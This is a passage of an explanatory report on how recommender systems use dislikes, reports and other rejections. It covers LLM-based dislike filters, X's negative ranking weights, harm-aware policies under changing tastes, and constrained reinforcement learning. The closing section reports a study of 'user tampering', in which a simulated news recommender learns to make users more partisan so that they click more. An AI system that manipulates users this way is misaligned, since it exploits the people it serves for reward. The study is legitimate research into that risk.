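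SIGformer outperformed the other methods on four of five datasets, and the negative feedback contributed. On KuaiRand, an average of 14.9% of a user's held-out positive items appeared in the top 20, compared with 11.7% when the researchers removed the negative feedback. But on Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, SiReN did worse than a standard model that used only positive feedback.

On four of the five datasets, SIGformer did best when its constant was set to pull "disliked" items slightly closer to the user. The exception was KuaiRec, another Kuaishou dataset, where a negative meant that the user had watched less than a tenth of the video. In the other four, the negatives were lower ratings or, for KuaiRand, videos that users had not clicked on. Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't use KuaiRand's flags to define negatives. Neither graph method has therefore been shown to keep unwanted items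 off the screen. Their accuracy results measure how well they find what people like, although a filter could still use the scores the models give to items.

### Models that infer why a user said no

A dislike doesn't show which feature of the item the user objected to. Someone who rejects a tarantula clip may dislike spiders, the close-up of the shed skin, or the narrator. Several recent systems predict what else the user would reject by using language models, which can draw on general knowledge about an item.

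*CoNRec*, from Alibaba, generates a list of products that a shopper on Taobao is likely to dislike. The researchers warn that blocking a whole category after a dislike removes too much. Predicting the shopper's next dislike was a poor training task, because people can only dislike what the recommender shows them. Only 7% of next dislikes fell in the category that the shopper disliked most. The figure rose to 18% when the researchers counted all dislikes over the following seven days, so they trained on this longer window. Likes also obscured dislikes. When the researchers gave an earlier language-model recommender the shopper's likes as well as dislikes, its hit rate fell by 45%.

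CoNRec reduces both problems by introducing the user's history in stages and rewarding predictions that resemble future dislikes and differ from future likes. When shown 20 products, one of which the user had disliked, it picked that one 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier method. Naming items from the full catalogue is harder, and one of CoNRec's 20 guesses matched a dislike in the next seven days only 4.4% of the time, or 3.0% for users with fewer than three past dislikes. The proposed use is a filter that removes products resembling the guesses, but Alibaba had not yet tested the filter on live shoppers.

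A system from Tencent goes further and tries to state the reason for each rejection. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a 36-year-old woman who follows food, animals and babies. A conventional recommender showed her a video of rabbits being barbecued outdoors because she liked food videos, and she found it cruel. Showing her fewer food videos would not address her objection.

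The researchers call feedback like this "multi-granular" because it ranges from a skip to a written complaint. They collected 320,000 interactions from about 10,000 users of Tencent News, including about 1,000 in which users explained a dislike. They sorted the reasons into offensive or upsetting subject matter, dull content, and disturbing images. The system uses three language-model agents. One infers a psychological profile from the user's history, another analyses the video's title and frames, and the third predicts whether the user will reject the video and why. Training rewards a correct yes-or-no prediction first, then the correct type of reason, and finally wording that resembles the user's real explanation, where one is available.

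The system was better at recognising openly objectionable videos than at predicting skips. It found 81% of the videos that had drawn explicit complaints, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but raised more false alarms. It correctly predicted whether users would skip a video 61.2% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that users skipped roughly 30% of the test videos, so a rule that never predicted a skip would have been right about 70% of the time. Such a rule would be useless as a filter, but the system caught 78% of skips only by predicting a skip for more than half of the videos, and about 60% of those predictions were wrong.

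In live use on Tencent News, the existing recommender proposed videos and the new system removed those it expected the user to reject.

| | Existing recommender | With the filter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a video watched | 47.6% | 53.8% | +13.0% |
| Fast skips | 23.7% | 14.3% | −39.7% |
| Dislikes | 0.61% | 0.35% | −42.6% |

The paper's abstract describes these results as a 6.2% increase in watch time and a 9.4% reduction in skips, but both figures are percentage points. The effects are many times larger than Google's, but the evidence is weaker. The test covered "selected users" over a few days, and Chen, Chen and colleagues don't say how many users there were, how they were chosen or whether they were assigned at random. These users may have been unusually critical, because they disliked 0.61% of videos, while all explicit feedback makes up about 0.3% of interactions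 according to the paper.

Meta ran a more informative test. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a post and writes specific reasons a user might want less of it, such as its subtopic or style. The user taps one, and the system adds it to a written profile of the user's interests and dislikes. A smaller language model then scores new posts against the profile. The system removes posts that score too low and reranks the rest.

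Over several months, Xu and colleagues compared this system with Meta's normal feed for randomly chosen adults in the United States and Canada. The system reduced dislikes by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%. Another group received the new buttons without the scoring and reranking. These users tapped more, but neither dislikes nor dismissals changed significantly.

The same paper suggests why a separate model was necessary. Meta's existing ranker already estimates the chance that a user will click "Show Less", a kind of prediction that platforms can subtract from an item's score. But this estimate hardly distinguished posts that matched a user's stated preferences from those that didn't. Its 90th percentile was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others.

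### What a platform needs

All of these methods need examples of rejection, and explicit ones are scarce. A platform can collect more by surveying users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender trained partly on survey answers. In a seven-day live test, reported satisfaction rose and reported dissatisfaction fell. Meta supplements explicit feedback with artificial labels, using a panel of language models to judge whether a post fits a user's profile. The panel agreed with human judges 96% of the time, so it is a good substitute for a human reading the profile, but it can't detect a dislike that the user never expressed.

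When a video is harmful, and not just disliked by some users, a platform can pool the evidence and suppress the video for everyone. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes a model that checks about 600,000 new Kuaishou videos a day and stops the platform from promoting those that break its rules. In live tests, users reported fewer videos. A model like this would not suppress videos that some users dislike but that break no rules, such as one of a tarantula.

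Training also has to be repeated, because users' tastes change and new items keep arriving. The work and computation required depend on which model the platform trains. Changing the retrieval objective means retraining a model that serves everyone, then running live tests to check that the new weights haven't damaged other recommendations. Those tests can overlook rejection. Kuaishou's tests of OneRec-V2 covered time spent, likes, follows and comments, but its report gives no rate of dislikes or user reports, even though dislikes were part of the training. A separate scoring model can take much less computation to train. For Meta's, the first stage of training took about 2.5 GPU hours for each pass through the data.

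Whoever trains the model needs control of the recommender, or at least access to its pipeline. Google's method needs full control of the retrieval model and its training. The Meta and Tencent systems can leave the main recommender unchanged, because they train a second model and apply it to the main recommender's output. They still need each user's history and the candidates before they are shown, so an outside developer couldn't build these systems without the platform's help.

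Users sometimes take back a dislike, as listeners on Yandex Music often do, and its effect is harder to undo once a model has been trained on it. Google could delete the dislike from a user's history at once, and the model would no longer use it as an input for the next recommendations. But whatever the model had learned from the dislike as a training label would remain in its weights until later training changed them.

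## Subtracting predicted reports from the ranking score

Platforms can also act on rejections at the ranking stage, by giving predicted rejections a negative weight in the ranking score. With the negative actions written separately, the weighted sum is:

score = Σ w · P(engagement action) − Σ c · P(negative action)

The negative actions are typically "report", "not interested", "block author" and "mute author". Each c is a positive number here, so a c of 100 is the same as a ranking weight of −100.

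### Why rare actions need large weights

Suppose a video's engagement terms add up to 0.10. The table shows its score under two possible weights for a report. (The numbers are invented.)

| Predicted chance of a report | Score if the weight is −1 | Score if the weight is −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0995 | 0.05 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0985 | −0.05 |

With a weight of −100, one more report per 1,000 viewings turns the video's positive score negative. The same increase hardly changes the score if the weight is −1, and the ranking would be almost the same if nobody ever reported anything.

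A large weight also magnifies prediction errors. If the model overestimates the chance of a report by 0.001, the video loses 0.10, which is its whole engagement score. With a weight of 1, the same error would subtract only 0.001. The predictions therefore need to be well calibrated, meaning that among viewings given a 0.001 chance of a report, about one in 1,000 should lead to a report.

Checking this takes a lot of data. A thousand viewings would produce, on average, half a report at the lower rate in the table and one and a half at the higher rate, so a single report could easily come from either. Ten thousand viewings would produce about five reports at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. No individual user watches enough videos of one kind to provide that much data, so engineers have to check calibration on groups of users or videos.

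If every prediction is twice as high as it should be, halving the weight fixes the score. But if the model is accurate about pranks and underestimates how often people reject content about spiders, no single weight will work for both.

The way training data is sampled can also make predicted report rates far too high. Because reports are rare, engineers may train the model on every report but only one in 100 of the other viewings. The model then predicts a rate of about 0.09 when the true rate is 0.001, and the penalty in the example would be about −9 instead of −0.1. Dividing the predicted odds by 100 corrects this.

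### The weights that X has published

X is the only major social network that has open-sourced parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It first did so in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives that year's weights as −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. A like had a weight of 0.5 in the worked example in *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by spending a little time rejecting what they didn't want.

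X published new weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on that release, lists the negative weights along with those for a like (0.5) and a reply (5). The last column of the table uses these weights to show how small a chance of each negative action would cancel a 5% chance of a reply.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Chance that cancels a 5% chance of a reply |
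|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | 1 in 936 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 1 in 235 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 1 in 173 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 1 in 125 |

Antipov explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct that conclusion. They also wrote that a report is on average more than 1,000 times less likely than a like.

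The penalty is usually modest. If reports are 1,000 times rarer than likes and carry 468 times the weight, the average post loses less than half as much from predicted reports as it gains from predicted likes, which have one of the smallest positive weights. A weight of −234 pushes a post far down the ranking only when the model predicts that this viewer is far more likely than usual to report it.

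The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how seriously X takes an action. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the weights partly make up for how rare each action is. Social Media Today notes that blocking somebody counts for less than pressing "not interested", but the smaller weight may only mean that X's model predicts blocks more often.

Each score depends on predictions for one viewer, so hostile users can't directly subtract points from a post by reporting it. According to Antipov, a negative action also mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts towards ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed. A group that opens a post from a link in a chat and reports it together should therefore have little influence on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect moderation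 or the training of the model.

### What happens after the subtraction

A post with a negative total stays in consideration. X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts keep their order relative to each other but rank below every post with a non-negative total. In the earlier example, the video with a score of −0.05 would get a tiny positive score.

One benefit of this step is that later adjustments work properly. For example, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. Because the step turns a negative score into a small positive one, this discount moves the post down. Without the step, the discount would raise a score of −0.05 to −0.0375 and move an unwanted post up.

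A post in this band has little chance of appearing, because X gathers a few thousand candidates and selects 50, of which the viewer gets 35. The posts that matter are those with a substantial chance of rejection but a total score still high enough to reach the top 50.

Pressing "not interested" may also take a few minutes to affect other posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X stores scored candidates for three minutes, and a refresh within that time can reuse them without running retrieval or the ranking model again. Someone who rejects the tarantula clip and refreshes immediately could therefore see other spider posts that X scored before the rejection.

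### Changing a weight without retraining

This method falls between retraining a recommender and filtering its output. Engineers have to train the model that predicts reports and keep it up to date, but they can then reorder everyone's feed by changing the weight on predicted reports in the ranking score, without altering the model.

X has done this repeatedly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked the weight on "not interested" across the company's releases, reading the code with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 around the end of November. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10%, which suggests that engineers were raising it and watching the result.

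Only the proportions between the weights affect the order of posts, so whether "not interested" now counts more against a post, as Mick writes, depends on which action it is compared with. In August, it had about 86 times the weight of a like. In the latest release it has about 79 times, because the weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. "Not interested" did gain weight relative to some other actions, including sharing a post by copying its link, whose weight stayed at 20.

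Outsiders can use the published code to test such changes. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that they can run the ranker themselves. But they can't confirm that X's servers use the same settings, and Mick found at least one switch in the ranking system that the public code doesn't include.

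Changing the weight on a prediction doesn't make the prediction more accurate. Meta's estimate of who would click "Show Less" barely separated wanted posts from unwanted ones, so giving it a larger weight would lower both by nearly the same amount. It would also increase the effect of any errors in the estimate.

The published weights don't show how well the method works. The notes X published with its code in May 2026 include no experiment measuring how much the negative weights reduce reports or blocks. Google's live tests varied the retrieval loss, not the ranking weights, so they don't answer the question either. The clearest test would keep the model fixed, give randomly chosen users a different weight on "not interested", and count what they reject. That count could still mislead, because users who tire of the button also press it less.

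### Adding survey answers to the score

Surveys offer a way around some of these problems. A platform can ask a sample of users whether a post was worth seeing, train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add the prediction to the same formula:

new score = old score + s · P(user would say the post was worth seeing)

The weight s can be smaller than the weight on a report, because survey respondents answer "yes" or "no" far more often than users report a post. The answers can also come from people who never press "not interested". But survey answers have their own bias, since people who respond may differ from those who ignore the question, and a survey about the whole feed doesn't identify which post caused a negative answer.

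The live test of the short-video recommender trained partly on questionnaires suggests that survey answers contain information missing from viewing and click data, though the test involved a trained model, not a change to a ranking weight.

X's feed has a slot for surveys at the twelfth position, but it is unclear from the walk-through whether the answers affect ranking. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose both their weights and how they measure long-term value to users. Anyone can now look up X's weight on a report, but without a measure of long-term value it is hard to judge whether a different weight would serve users better.

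### When engagement outweighs rejection

The method's main weakness is that enough predicted engagement can outweigh a predicted rejection, which is how the tarantula clip ranked above the heron. With X's August weights, a 1% chance that the viewer presses "not interested" subtracts 0.43 from a post's score, and a 10% chance of a reply adds 0.50. If nothing else differs, X would rank a post with both above one that the viewer would neither reject nor reply to.

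A predicted reply offsets even more negative feedback when the user and the poster follow each other. For original posts in that case, X raised the weight on a reply from 5 to 20, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A 5% chance of a reply then adds 1.0 to the score, enough to cancel a 2.3% chance of "not interested". If a friend keeps posting spiders and the user often replies to ask them to stop, those replies count in favour of showing the user more spiders.

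Replies deserve particular suspicion. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 randomly selected X users about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared each person's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts they followed, as Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them.

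The conflict was clearest in what people replied to. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein suggests that the recommender learns more from them than from more common actions. This fits the published weights, in which a reply counts ten times as much as a like. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of those weights, because retrieval also helps decide which posts reach the algorithmic feed. It also didn't measure reports, and people may want to see some posts that conflict with their values.

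X's current formula also rewards predicted viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved of the 2023 version partly because it seemed to leave out predictions of whether a user would pause on a post, which can favour things that people can't help looking at. The August 2026 version adds 0.004 for each second that the viewer is predicted to spend on a post. If those seconds enter the formula without rescaling, a prediction that a horrified viewer will watch all 20 seconds of the tarantula clip adds 0.08 to its score. That would offset a predicted chance of about one in 540 that the viewer will select "not interested".

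Engineers can reduce the reward for engagement instead of increasing the penalty for rejection. Mick reports that in November X introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the label for replies, predicted replies will no longer count towards the post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force. The rule also wouldn't affect the tarantula clip, which isn't designed to attract replies.

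Even perfectly calibrated predictions would give many people little protection, because the model predicts whether they will press a button, not whether they will dislike the post. Most users on Kuaishou, for example, flag nothing. Two users might hate spiders equally, but one presses "not interested" on one spider post in 50 and the other never presses anything. With accurate predictions and the August weight, each spider post's score drops by 0.86 for the first user and not at all for the second. The second user benefits only if the model overestimates their chance of pressing the button, perhaps because they resemble people who do.

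X filters out posts from blocked authors and posts with muted words before scoring, so expected replies can't outweigh these kinds of rejection. A platform could similarly drop any post whose estimated chance of being marked "not interested" exceeds a fixed limit. It would have to choose the limit, and a strict one would also remove posts the user would have liked.

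## Learning a policy when recommendations change the user

A ranking score predicts a user's tastes, but recommendations can also change those tastes. A teenager who watches one low-calorie recipe after another may start looking for stricter diets, perhaps on a website the platform doesn't control. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) looked for a policy for choosing recommendations that accounts for how the user's tastes will change.

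Their recommender never shows a harmful item, because they assume that the platform's filters have already removed every one. Harm happens only when the user turns down the recommendations and freely chooses something else, on or off the platform. The policy should maximise:

objective = P(click) − μ · P(harm)

P(click) is the chance that the user accepts a recommendation, and P(harm) is the chance that they end up choosing a harmful item. The weight μ is the number of clicks the designers would give up to prevent one harmful choice.

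### With fixed tastes, the weight on harm has no effect

In the model, an item's score is e^(**u · v**), where **u** describes the user's taste and **v** the item, much as in Instagram's two-tower network. If the recommended items have a total score of s, the user accepts one of them with probability s/(s + c). The constant c sets how readily the user ignores recommendations. A user who ignores them may pick any item at all, with a probability proportional to its score. The chance of harm is therefore:

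P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) · h

Here h is the harmful items' share of the total score of all items. As long as the user's taste stays fixed, h does too, and nothing the recommender shows can alter it. Putting this into the objective gives:

objective = (1 + μh) · P(click) − μh

This objective increases with P(click) whatever the value of μ, so the best policy is to show the items with the highest scores, as an ordinary recommender does. Chee and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. Raising μ therefore doesn't change the feed. Each time the user accepts a recommendation, they have one fewer chance to choose something harmful, so the recommender can reduce harm only by being more attractive.

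A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Content lies on a scale from baking to extreme dieting, with a baking video at −1, a low-calorie recipe at +1 and a crash-diet video at +2. Only the crash-diet video is harmful, and it is on another website. The teenager's taste is 0.2, c is 1, and the platform shows one item at a time. If the platform shows the recipe, the chance of a click is 0.550 and the chance of harm is 0.190. If it shows the baking video, the chances are 0.450 and 0.232. The recipe gets more clicks and leads to less harm, so it is the better choice for any value of μ.

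### Tastes that drift toward what people consume

Chee and colleagues then let the user's taste move a little toward each item the user consumes, while an inherent taste keeps pulling it back:

next taste = ρ · inherent taste + η · item consumed + (1 − ρ − η) · current taste

The weight η is the pull of the consumed item and ρ is the pull of the inherent taste. The model allows harmful and safe items to have different pulls, and it follows the average user, so "item consumed" means the average over everything the user might choose. The taste stops moving when:

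long-run taste = (ρ · inherent taste + η · average item consumed) / (ρ + η)

The average item consumed depends on the taste, so the taste appears on both sides of this equation. A taste that satisfies the equation is a fixed point. One can look for it by putting in a taste, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result.

The example assumes the two pulls are equal, so the long-run taste is halfway between 0.2 and the average item consumed. If the platform always shows the recipe, a teenager with a taste of 0.2 consumes items that average 0.98, so the first result is 0.591. Further rounds of the calculation give 0.668 and 0.675 before settling at 0.676.

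| Item the platform always shows | Clicks, fixed taste | Harm, fixed taste | Long-run taste | Clicks, long run | Harm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-calorie recipe (+1) | 0.550 | 0.190 | 0.676 | 0.663 | 0.206 |
| Baking video (−1) | 0.450 | 0.232 | 0.042 | 0.490 | 0.180 |

The recipe still gets more clicks, and the teenager ignores the platform less often than before. But when they do choose for themselves, they pick the crash-diet video 61% of the time, up from 42%, and total harm rises. With the baking video, that share falls to 35%.

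The weight on harm, μ, now affects the choice of policy. Always showing the baking video loses about 17 clicks per 100 recommendations and prevents about 2.6 harmful choices, which is worthwhile if μ is above about 6.7.

Chee and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition under which there is exactly one long-run taste and repetition is certain to find it. The condition requires short item vectors, so that a change in taste has little effect on what the user consumes. They write that it loses no generality, because engineers can shrink the item vectors and lengthen the user's inherent taste by the same factor without changing the initial scores.

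Rescaling the item vectors to make them shorter also makes them move the user's taste less, which weakens the drift that the model is supposed to describe. Nor does it always satisfy the condition. With the settings of the paper's film experiment, it could do so only if all the films' initial scores for a user were within about 0.1% of each other. Still, the calculation settled for every user and policy in that experiment, and it settles in the example here, although neither meets the condition.

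### Finding a policy that anticipates the drift

One natural way to account for changing tastes is to alternate between two steps. The recommender picks the best items for the user's current taste, then calculates where that taste will settle. It repeats both steps with the new taste until nothing changes. Data scientists often solve problems with two unknowns this way.

The procedure fails here because it treats the taste as fixed each time it picks items. By the first theorem, μ then has no effect on the choice or on any later step. In the example, the procedure picks the recipe at a taste of 0.2. This raises the taste to 0.676, where the recipe is even further ahead, so the procedure stops. Starting with the baking video wouldn't help, since the resulting taste of 0.042 still slightly favours the recipe. With μ at 100, the procedure ends with an objective of −19.9, although the baking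 video would give −17.5.

The third theorem shows that this shortfall can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses two safe items that appeal to a user almost equally. One closely resembles a harmful item in features the user doesn't yet care about, and the other is the opposite in those features. The procedure picks the first item because its score is slightly higher, and the user's taste then drifts toward the harmful item. The other safe item would have attracted almost as many clicks with hardly any harm. The loss from that mistake grows with μ. This is a worst case, and the procedure did much better with real films.

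Chee and colleagues instead calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the objective once the user's taste had settled again. The change has a direct part, because different items attract different numbers of clicks, and an indirect part, because the long-run taste moves. No formula gives the long-run taste outright, but a standard result in calculus, the implicit function theorem, gives its rate of change. When taste is a single number:

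change in long-run taste = immediate push on taste / (1 − feedback)

"Feedback" is how far the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation moves when the taste moves by one unit. If the platform always shows the baking video, the feedback is about 0.61, and an immediate push grows to about 2.5 times its size. The push grows because a slight shift toward dieting makes the teenager choose more diet videos, which shift their taste again. If taste has more than one dimension, the division becomes a set of linear equations.

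A standard optimiser then changes the policy step by step in whichever direction raises the objective. It can still get stuck. Suppose μ is 10 and the platform may mix the two items:

| Policy | Clicks | Harm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the recipe | 0.663 | 0.206 | −1.39 |
| Each item half of the time | 0.500 | 0.269 | −2.19 |
| Always the baking video | 0.490 | 0.180 | −1.31 |

Mixing the two items is much worse than recommending either alone, because the teenager often turns down the baking video and the recipes sustain the teenager's interest in dieting. An optimiser that starts from "always the recipe" would therefore stay there, since a first step toward baking would make things worse. Chee and colleagues start theirs from nine different policies for each user and keep the best result, which isn't guaranteed to be the best possible policy.

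Another difficulty is the size of the policy, which in the main version of the method has a separate probability for every set of items the platform might show. This is manageable when the platform shows one item at a time, but the short-video platform in *GoalRank* shows six videos out of 120 candidates, which allows about 3.7 billion sets. Chee and colleagues also describe a version that decides on each item independently, which would need only 120 probabilities. The number of videos shown would then be right on average but vary between visits.

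### Testing the policy on simulated film viewers

Chee and colleagues tested the method using ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each of five genres, they took 100 users and the 100 films with the most ratings, and summarised each film and each user's taste in 12 numbers. They treated a film as harmful if the parental guide on the film site IMDb rated it "Severe" in any of five categories: sex and nudity, violence and gore, profanity, alcohol and drugs, or frightening scenes.

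The rest of the experiment was a simulation, and no real users received recommendations from these policies. Each user's inherent taste was estimated from the ratings, and the model calculated what that user would watch and how their taste would drift. The estimates were rough, with predicted ratings typically off by 1.4 to 1.9 stars.

They compared four policies. The gradient policy is their own, and the alternating policy is the flawed procedure described above. The third always shows what suits the user's inherent taste, and the fourth picks safe films at random. Each cell in the next table gives the long-run percentage chance of a click, then of harm. The last column compares the gradient policy's objective value with the best of the other three.

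| Genre | Gradient | Alternating | Inherent taste | Random | Gain over best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0 / 5.5 | 77.4 / 7.0 | 77.8 / 7.1 | 48.7 / 16.2 | 25% |
| Adventure | 67.6 / 4.1 | 66.6 / 4.5 | 64.5 / 4.8 | 30.3 / 9.5 | 9% |
| Comedy | 71.7 / 4.5 | 68.4 / 5.4 | 64.5 / 6.2 | 30.6 / 11.6 | 19% |
| Fantasy | 64.9 / 3.4 | 66.2 / 3.4 | 60.3 / 4.0 | 22.3 / 8.2 | 0.2% |
| Sci-Fi | 81.2 / 3.7 | 74.2 / 5.5 | 74.9 / 5.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 37% |

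The paper's headline result is that the policies perform up to 77% better than the baselines. That figure compares the gradient policy for science fiction with random recommendations, which hardly any platform would use. Against the strongest alternative, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 37%. These percentages measure gains in the objective, in which one harmful choice cancels 100 clicks. For science fiction, harmful choices fell from 5.4% under the best alternative to 3.7%, a 31% reduction.

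Chee and colleagues' gradient policy got more clicks and caused less harm than its competitors in four of the five genres. The exception was fantasy, where the alternating policy got slightly more clicks with the same amount of harm, although Chee and colleagues write that their policy did better on both measures in every genre. The gradient policy favoured films that users would come to like and that differed clearly from the harmful ones, so users clicked more and their tastes drifted away from the harmful films.

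Some of the simulation's settings favored the gradient policy. Safe films had twice the pull of harmful ones (0.5 against 0.25), and when Chee and colleagues made harmful films more attractive, the gradient policy lost its advantage and behaved like the alternating policy. The gap also narrowed when the user's inherent taste had a stronger pull, because any policy then had less room to influence the user. Chee and colleagues chose c separately for each genre to make harm as common as possible while users still accepted more than half of the alternating policy's recommendations.

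The rates of clicks and harm stayed roughly the same as μ, the weight on harm, rose. Chee and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may not have found the best policies, or that it may have gained more by raising clicks than by reducing harm directly. They also report that the gradient policy did better than the others on both measures even when μ was zero, so most of its advantage seems to come from anticipating how tastes will change rather than from penalising harm.

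De Toni and colleagues later cited this work as learning "custom policies from user feedback", which is true only in that the simulated users' tastes came from ratings. They also wrongly counted it among the studies that infer harm from low ratings. In this work, harm depended on the parental guide and not on the viewer's rating, so a film with severe violence counted as harmful even for a viewer who gave it five stars.

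A platform could in principle apply the method to items that each user has flagged, or would be likely to flag, instead of to harmful films. For the user who can't stand spiders, the policy might then show fewer beetle videos if watching them tended to lead to tarantula videos. Chee and colleagues didn't test this, and their model may not suit it, because they assume that people grow fonder of whatever they consume. A tarantula video may only strengthen this user's dislike, an effect they leave as an open question.

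The method also requires data on which harmful items exist outside the platform and how strongly each attracts the user, most of which a platform can't observe. De Toni and colleagues' filter avoids the problem by assuming that what a user rejects stays the same, and they suggest user profiles that change over time as a possible extension.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit on harm

Reinforcement learning can take later effects into account without a formula for how tastes move, because it learns from the total reward over a whole sequence of recommendations. The simplest way to include harm is to subtract it from the reward, as Kuaishou does with its −1 for a disliked video. The other way is to treat harm as a constraint:

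maximise expected total engagement, subject to expected total harm ≤ d

The Lagrangian method, a common approach, still uses a weight on harm but adjusts it during training. The weight rises while harm is above the limit d and falls while harm is below it. Designers therefore choose how much harm to tolerate instead of how many clicks a harmful choice is worth. In the dieting example, any limit between 0.180 and 0.206 would rule out always showing the recipe but allow the baking video.

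A recommender can meet a limit on average harm while a small group of users is badly affected. Suppose 95 users each see one risky video a week and five each see 60. The average is about four, which would meet a limit of five. Singh, Halpern and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with a method summarised in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They maximised positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to what they called "health risk". To do this they used conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst-off fraction of cases. For the worst-off 5% in the example, that average is 60, far above the limit.

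The constraint can also come from the user's own words. *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) studies recommenders that users can correct in writing. Such a recommender has to try new items to learn, and some of these go against what the user has already said. The paper adds a constraint to the reinforcement learning to reduce these violations. After a user writes "no spiders", for example, the recommender should show fewer spiders while it tries other animals. This constraint is closer to suppressing unwanted items than a limit on health risk is, because each user sets the standard.

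*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) considers harmful content that attracts engagement immediately but has bad effects later, such as users leaving the platform. When signs of harm appear, a typical system suppresses similar content by temporarily penalizing it. Once the penalty has faded and the same situation arises again, the same policy can set off the same chain of harmful recommendations, which the paper calls "replay".

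*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* argues that giving a policy a longer memory would not solve the problem, because the memory changes which items the policy picks but not how far those items spread once picked. It proposes storing the memory in the part of the platform that controls exposure, so that content with a harmful history would no longer reach people as it did before. This matters most when the policy might pick such an item again, since the item's potential to spread would make no difference if the policy reliably avoided it.

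Excessively long sessions can harm users even when no single video is objectionable. In a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, Patania, Papini and Ognibene trained a recommender with two modules, one that maximises engagement and one that discourages such sessions. They used a model from neuroscience to simulate users who differ in impulsiveness, then compared the recommender with one that only maximises engagement.

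*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes a reward that balances engagement against long-term well-being and accounts for the user's emotional state. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, and a platform that adopted it would first need a way to estimate how people feel. A mistaken estimate could do as much damage as a mistaken prediction of a report, because the policy would pursue the wrong goal over a whole series of recommendations.

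Constraints in reinforcement learning usually limit expected harm during training, but they don't guarantee that harm will stay below the limit for new users. Conformal methods, which set a threshold using held-out data, can provide such a guarantee under certain assumptions.

### Policies that gain clicks by changing people

One risk of planning ahead is that reinforcement learning may find a way to change users' tastes if doing so would bring in more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a hypothetical world where recommendations don't affect people's preferences.

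Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on later, and those clicks determine the reward. The algorithm can exploit this chain without any representation of opinions if it learns that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later. They stress that the chain makes tampering possible but not certain, because training also has to find a change in the user's opinions that increases the reward.

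They tested this in a simulation of political news. A recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point for each click. It tracks only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. The five simulated users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources.

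Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in an effect based on research into polarisation on social media. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The centrist user doesn't react this way.

They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. For the left-wing users, the trained policy had three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed left-wing articles to users who had become more partisan. For right-wing users, the policy followed the same phases with left and right swapped. The centrist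 user mostly got centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with simulated users who had not been part of the training.

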